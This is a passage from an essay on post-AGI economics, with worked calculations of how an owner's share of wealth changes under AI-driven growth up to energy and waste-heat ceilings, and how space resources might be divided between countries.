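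Human founders keep a stake for reasons that would not apply to an obedient AI system. Nobody can own a person's talent, and investors want a founder to have something to lose so she keeps working hard. Gârleanu and Panageas assume in their model that entrepreneurs can't sell all of a new firm. If Bruno's AI system thinks of a new company, builds it and runs it, Bruno owns all of it. Anna's system could do the same for her. If she has half as much money as Bruno, her system can start about half as many companies, and she gets roughly the same rate of return.

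People without capital would then have little chance of becoming the next founders, because developing an idea would take computing power instead of a clever person's time. Someone who owned only an index fund would still miss out on the gains from new firms, but those gains would go to the owners of the systems that produced the inventions, most of whom would already be rich.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on the essay that the entrepreneurs might not be owned by anyone. Citing Millidge, he argued that AIs would understand the new kinds of capital better than people do, and that the human share would more likely be roughly zero. He returned to the point in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, which asks economists to state their assumption: "in your model, do AIs own capital?" AIs might belong to people, as machines do, or to themselves. In a discussion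 below that post, Kulveit put the chance that Trammell's central assumptions hold at about one in a hundred.

He argues in part that an analysis can depend on many unexamined assumptions. If there are ten, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent. But if AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, several of the other assumptions, such as secure property and human control of investment, would also be more likely to hold.

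Zvi agrees with Kulveit and sees a dilemma for the law. If AIs can't own property, they will struggle to trade and do business. If they can, the AIs told to seek the highest return will end up with all the capital, even if everyone respects human property rights.

The kind of leakage that Kulveit and Millidge fear most can't happen if AI systems are faithfully obedient. An obedient AI system trades for its principal, and whatever it earns belongs to that principal. One reply to Millidge describes a hypothetical industrial revolution in which aristocrats who held a given fraction of the capital also had that fraction of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. It concludes that if obedient AI systems can compete with independent ones, and nobody resorts to violence, people would probably keep most of the capital even without a ban on independent systems. Millidge's remedy also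 depends on obedience, since he wants to keep AI systems under human instruction and prevent any from supporting themselves. He sees little commercial reason to build independent ones.

Anna's own AI system obeys her, but the systems inside a company she has invested in obey whoever controls it. If the managers tell those systems to issue the managers new shares worth 1 percent of the company every year, the systems will do it, and Anna will lose as much as she would to a 1 percent fee. If the managers take a fifth of the profits, she will lose far more in a boom. AI could help her notice this, but she would still need enough votes or a court to stop it.

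People could also create independent AI owners on purpose. Someone might free an AI out of concern for its welfare, or leave it a fortune. An AI that didn't have to pay for human wants and reinvested everything would behave like Bruno, so a few such AIs could outgrow everyone who consumes, just as a small minority of human reinvestors could.

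## Where growth stops and shares become fixed

A reinvestor can pull further ahead only while there is something left to build. If growth eventually stops, Anna's final share depends on how much she spends before then, and faster growth gives her less time to spend.

The sun's output is one such ceiling. The sun emits about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, of which 1.75 × 10¹⁷ reach Earth, according to the science education site of UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research. Earth receives less than a billionth of the total, so an economy that already used all the sunlight reaching Earth could grow roughly another billionfold before it used everything the sun emits. That is about 30 doublings, and the natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7.

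### Loss per doubling and loss per year

Let F be the factor by which the economy grows before it stops. At a constant growth rate g, this takes ln(F)/g years. Anna's odds against Bruno shrink at the rate of the growth gap throughout, so by the end they are

e^(−gap × ln(F)/g) = F^(−gap/g)

times what they were. This derivation and the worked examples in this section are original calculations unless a source is given.

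Suppose owners like Bruno already hold most of the world's wealth, so the economy grows at nearly the same rate as the return, r. If Anna spends 3 percent of her wealth a year, her odds are multiplied by F^(−0.03/r), and the exponent gets closer to zero as growth speeds up. If she instead spends 30 percent of her income, her wealth grows more slowly than Bruno's by 0.3r. The return then cancels out of the exponent, so her odds are multiplied by F^(−0.3) however fast the economy grows.

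| Return and growth | Time to grow a billionfold | Odds left if she spends 3 percent of her wealth | Odds left if she spends 30 percent of her income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 207 years | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 30 percent | 69 years | 13 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 100 percent | 21 years | 54 percent | 0.2 percent |

If Anna and Bruno start with equal wealth and she spends 3 percent of hers a year, she ends up with 35 percent of their combined wealth after the fastest boom and 0.2 percent after the slowest. If she instead spends 30 percent of her income, the ratio of her wealth to his falls by 19 percent each time his wealth doubles. This is true whether the doubling takes seven years or eight months, so a faster boom only makes the same loss happen sooner.

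The 30 percent figure is plausible. Binder cites a survey of economists in which the average curvature is 1.35. At a return of 30 percent, a planner with that curvature and an impatience of 2 percent would spend 31 percent of her income.

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares two countries that start at the same size. One saves everything and grows at 80 percent a year, while the other saves half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. By the time the first has grown a billionfold, the second has grown only about 32,000-fold.

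Anna does worse if other owners also consume, because the economy then grows more slowly than the return and takes longer to reach the ceiling. In Binder's emergency case, the return is 59 percent and growth is 32 percent. If those rates held for the whole billionfold expansion, spending 30 percent of her income would leave Anna with about a thousandth of a percent of her starting odds.

She could also postpone her spending. At a return of 100 percent, she would have to live very frugally for 21 years to keep her place, which a patient person might manage, but at 10 percent she would have to do so for two centuries.

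### Lower and higher ceilings

The world is still far from using as much energy as sunlight brings to Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put today's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 trillion watts. By their figures, it could grow about 8,600-fold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and 19 trillion-fold before it matched the sun's whole output. Growing from today's use to the sun's whole output would therefore take 44 doublings, not 30.

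The table shows what Anna would have left at several stopping points, assuming output rises in proportion to energy use. The tenfold cap is an invented example of regulation.

| Where growth stops | Growth from today | Doublings | Odds left, 3 percent of wealth, 30 percent growth | Odds left, 3 percent of wealth, 100 percent growth | Odds left, 30 percent of income, any speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
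| Governments cap energy use at ten times today's | 10-fold | 3.3 | 79 percent | 93 percent | 50 percent |
| Solar panels cover all land | 330-fold | 8.4 | 56 percent | 84 percent | 18 percent |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 12°C | 1,100-fold | 10 | 50 percent | 81 percent | 12 percent |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600-fold | 13 | 40 percent | 76 percent | 7 percent |
| Energy use equals the sun's whole output | 19 trillion-fold | 44 | 5 percent | 40 percent | 0.01 percent |

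The land limit comes from the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where Binder estimates that solar panels on all land would supply about 6,000 trillion watts. The panels in Binder's design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 trillion watts, and of tin at about 1,000 trillion. But builders could extract iodine from seawater, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. Shortages like these seem more likely to slow growth for a while than to stop it.

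Waste heat is harder to avoid, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Its effect is tiny at present, which Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for human greenhouse gases. But the warming rises roughly in proportion to energy use. They suggest that 6°C of warming might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that at 42°C the planet could start to lose its water. The 12°C limit in the table comes from *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018), which calculates that the Earth would warm that much if people used 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts.

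Fusion would not help with this. Nachtrieb and Smith find that the oceans contain enough fusion fuel for energy use to grow roughly a billionfold, but the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water after about 22,000-fold growth. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the Earth anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, they add at most 30 percent as much heat as fusion or fossil fuels for the same energy. Even a tenfold reduction in heat would allow only 3.3 more doublings, or a little over two years of growth at a rate of 100 percent.

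Industry could escape the heat limit by moving into space, and could then grow until it used the sun's whole output. Growth of 100 percent a year could not last much beyond that. A civilisation spreading through evenly spaced stars at that rate would have to expand faster than light once its edge was three light-years from the sun, before it reached the nearest star, which is more than four light-years away. At 10 percent a year, Nachtrieb and Smith's figures allow about nine more doublings after industry uses all of the sun's output.

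Energy is an imperfect measure of how far output could grow. If people learned to produce ten times as much with each unit of energy, output could rise another tenfold at any of these ceilings, and an owner who spent 30 percent of her income would again lose half her remaining odds.

A law that lowers the limit on total growth helps an owner who spends a fixed percentage of her wealth keep her share, while a law that slows growth makes her lose more of it. At 30 percent growth, Anna keeps 79 percent of her odds if energy use is capped at ten times today's level, and 13 percent if it can expand a billionfold. If regulators halve the growth rate to 15 percent and leave the billionfold limit in place, she keeps only 1.6 percent, because she has twice as long to spend before growth stops. Governments that slowed growth to protect owners like her could easily leave them worse off.

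### After the last doubling

Suppose solar collectors fill all the usable space around the sun, and Anna owns a tenth of them. As long as she replaces the ones that wear out, she can spend the rest of her income and still own a tenth, though the same spending would have drastically shrunk her share during the boom. Bruno can save as much as he likes, but he has nothing new to build, so he can gain on her only if she or someone else sells him collectors.

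Her share stays fixed only if she lives within her income and others respect her property. If she sells 3 percent of her collectors every year, her holding halves every 23 years, just as it would have during the boom.

She would also be extraordinarily rich even with a very small share. An owner with 0.2 percent of the sun's output would have more than four million times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight.

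A country's share may not become fixed when its growth ends, because much of its lead may come from better technology. In Davidson's example in his Forethought post, the United States pulls ahead until it produces 90 percent of world output, then reaches the limits of technology and stops growing. Other countries then catch up by copying its technology. But if the United States claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, its lead becomes permanent, because the others have far less to work with even after they have matched its technology.

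*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Russia as a precedent. Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and it is still powerful today largely because of that land. But Russia took much of the land from people who already lived there. Nobody lives on the asteroids, so a country could claim most of them without making anyone else poorer in absolute terms.

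### Whether the leader could take more than its share

Davidson's argument so far requires only that countries claim space in proportion to their output, so that a country with 60 percent of world output gets 60 percent of space. He also considers a winner-takes-all race, in which the same country gets more than 90 percent, and leaves open which is more likely. Other countries would have good reason to resist if they expected such a race, though the leader might be able to credibly promise not to interfere with them afterwards.

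A head start alone could put one company far ahead of its rivals. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a company that mines asteroids, turns the material into solar collectors, and uses their power to mine more. In its model, the area of the collectors grows about 80-fold in four years. If one company started with $500 million and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to spend $40 billion to match it.

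That is growth of about 110 percent a year. If a country with 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world invest in proportion to their size, but the country starts τ years earlier, the odds when they run out of sunlight to claim are

1.5 × e^(1.1τ)

With no head start, the leader gets 60 percent. A one-year head start gives it 82 percent, two years 93 percent, and just under four years 99 percent. The split stays proportional only if everyone starts at nearly the same time.

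One commenter on the post expects this. Anyone able to build self-replicating factories in space could also build them on Earth, so every country with the technology would already be racing to grow, and none would let a rival start a year early. According to the post, though, a rival might not notice. Collectors a few millimetres thick would be nearly invisible from Earth if turned edge-on, and the owner could say they were only powering a mine. The author thinks this has only about a 20 percent chance of working, and that it wouldn't work for long.

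Owners could also block each other's light by building closer to the sun. Rivals would then move inwards until their collectors overheated, and the owner with the most heat-resistant collectors might end up with most of the energy.

A leader might instead try to trap everyone else on Earth by filling the orbits around it with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds that this would be difficult. Today's debris would destroy about one in two million spacecraft on their way out. Even if accidental collisions made the danger 500,000 times worse, 78 percent would get through. About a million tons of debris in the worst sizes and orbits could stop ordinary launches, though better shielding might still let spacecraft through. Man-made objects now in orbit total nearly 15,000 tons. The remaining worry is that a country could establish a self-sufficient base in space and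 then release fine debris on purpose.

In a comment on the forum post, Davidson doubted that space would add much, because he thinks the leader could gain a decisive advantage from growth on Earth alone. Under his growth equation, a country that started with 60 percent of output would have 99.8 percent by the time its own output had grown a thousandfold, which is about as much growth as waste heat would allow on Earth. But if growth stayed exponential at the same rate for everyone, the country would still have 60 percent, and the division of space would matter a great deal.

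Law could make that division more equal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if seizing space resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. There is little agreement to build on so far. The Space Review notes that China and Russia have refused to sign the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for activity in space, and that changing the underlying treaties requires the consent of the countries involved. American law already allows companies to mine asteroids.

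How governments divide space could matter more to a private owner than decades of saving. If they divided it in proportion to wealth once the economy had grown a thousandfold, and Anna had spent 30 percent of her income until then, her claims would leave her with 13 percent of her original odds. She could keep those claims by not selling them. If space went to whoever built there first, she would need to own shares in the builders. If governments instead divided the sun's output equally among 8 billion people, each person would get more than a quarter as much energy as Earth receives from the sun, and Anna's and Bruno's earlier wealth would hardly matter.
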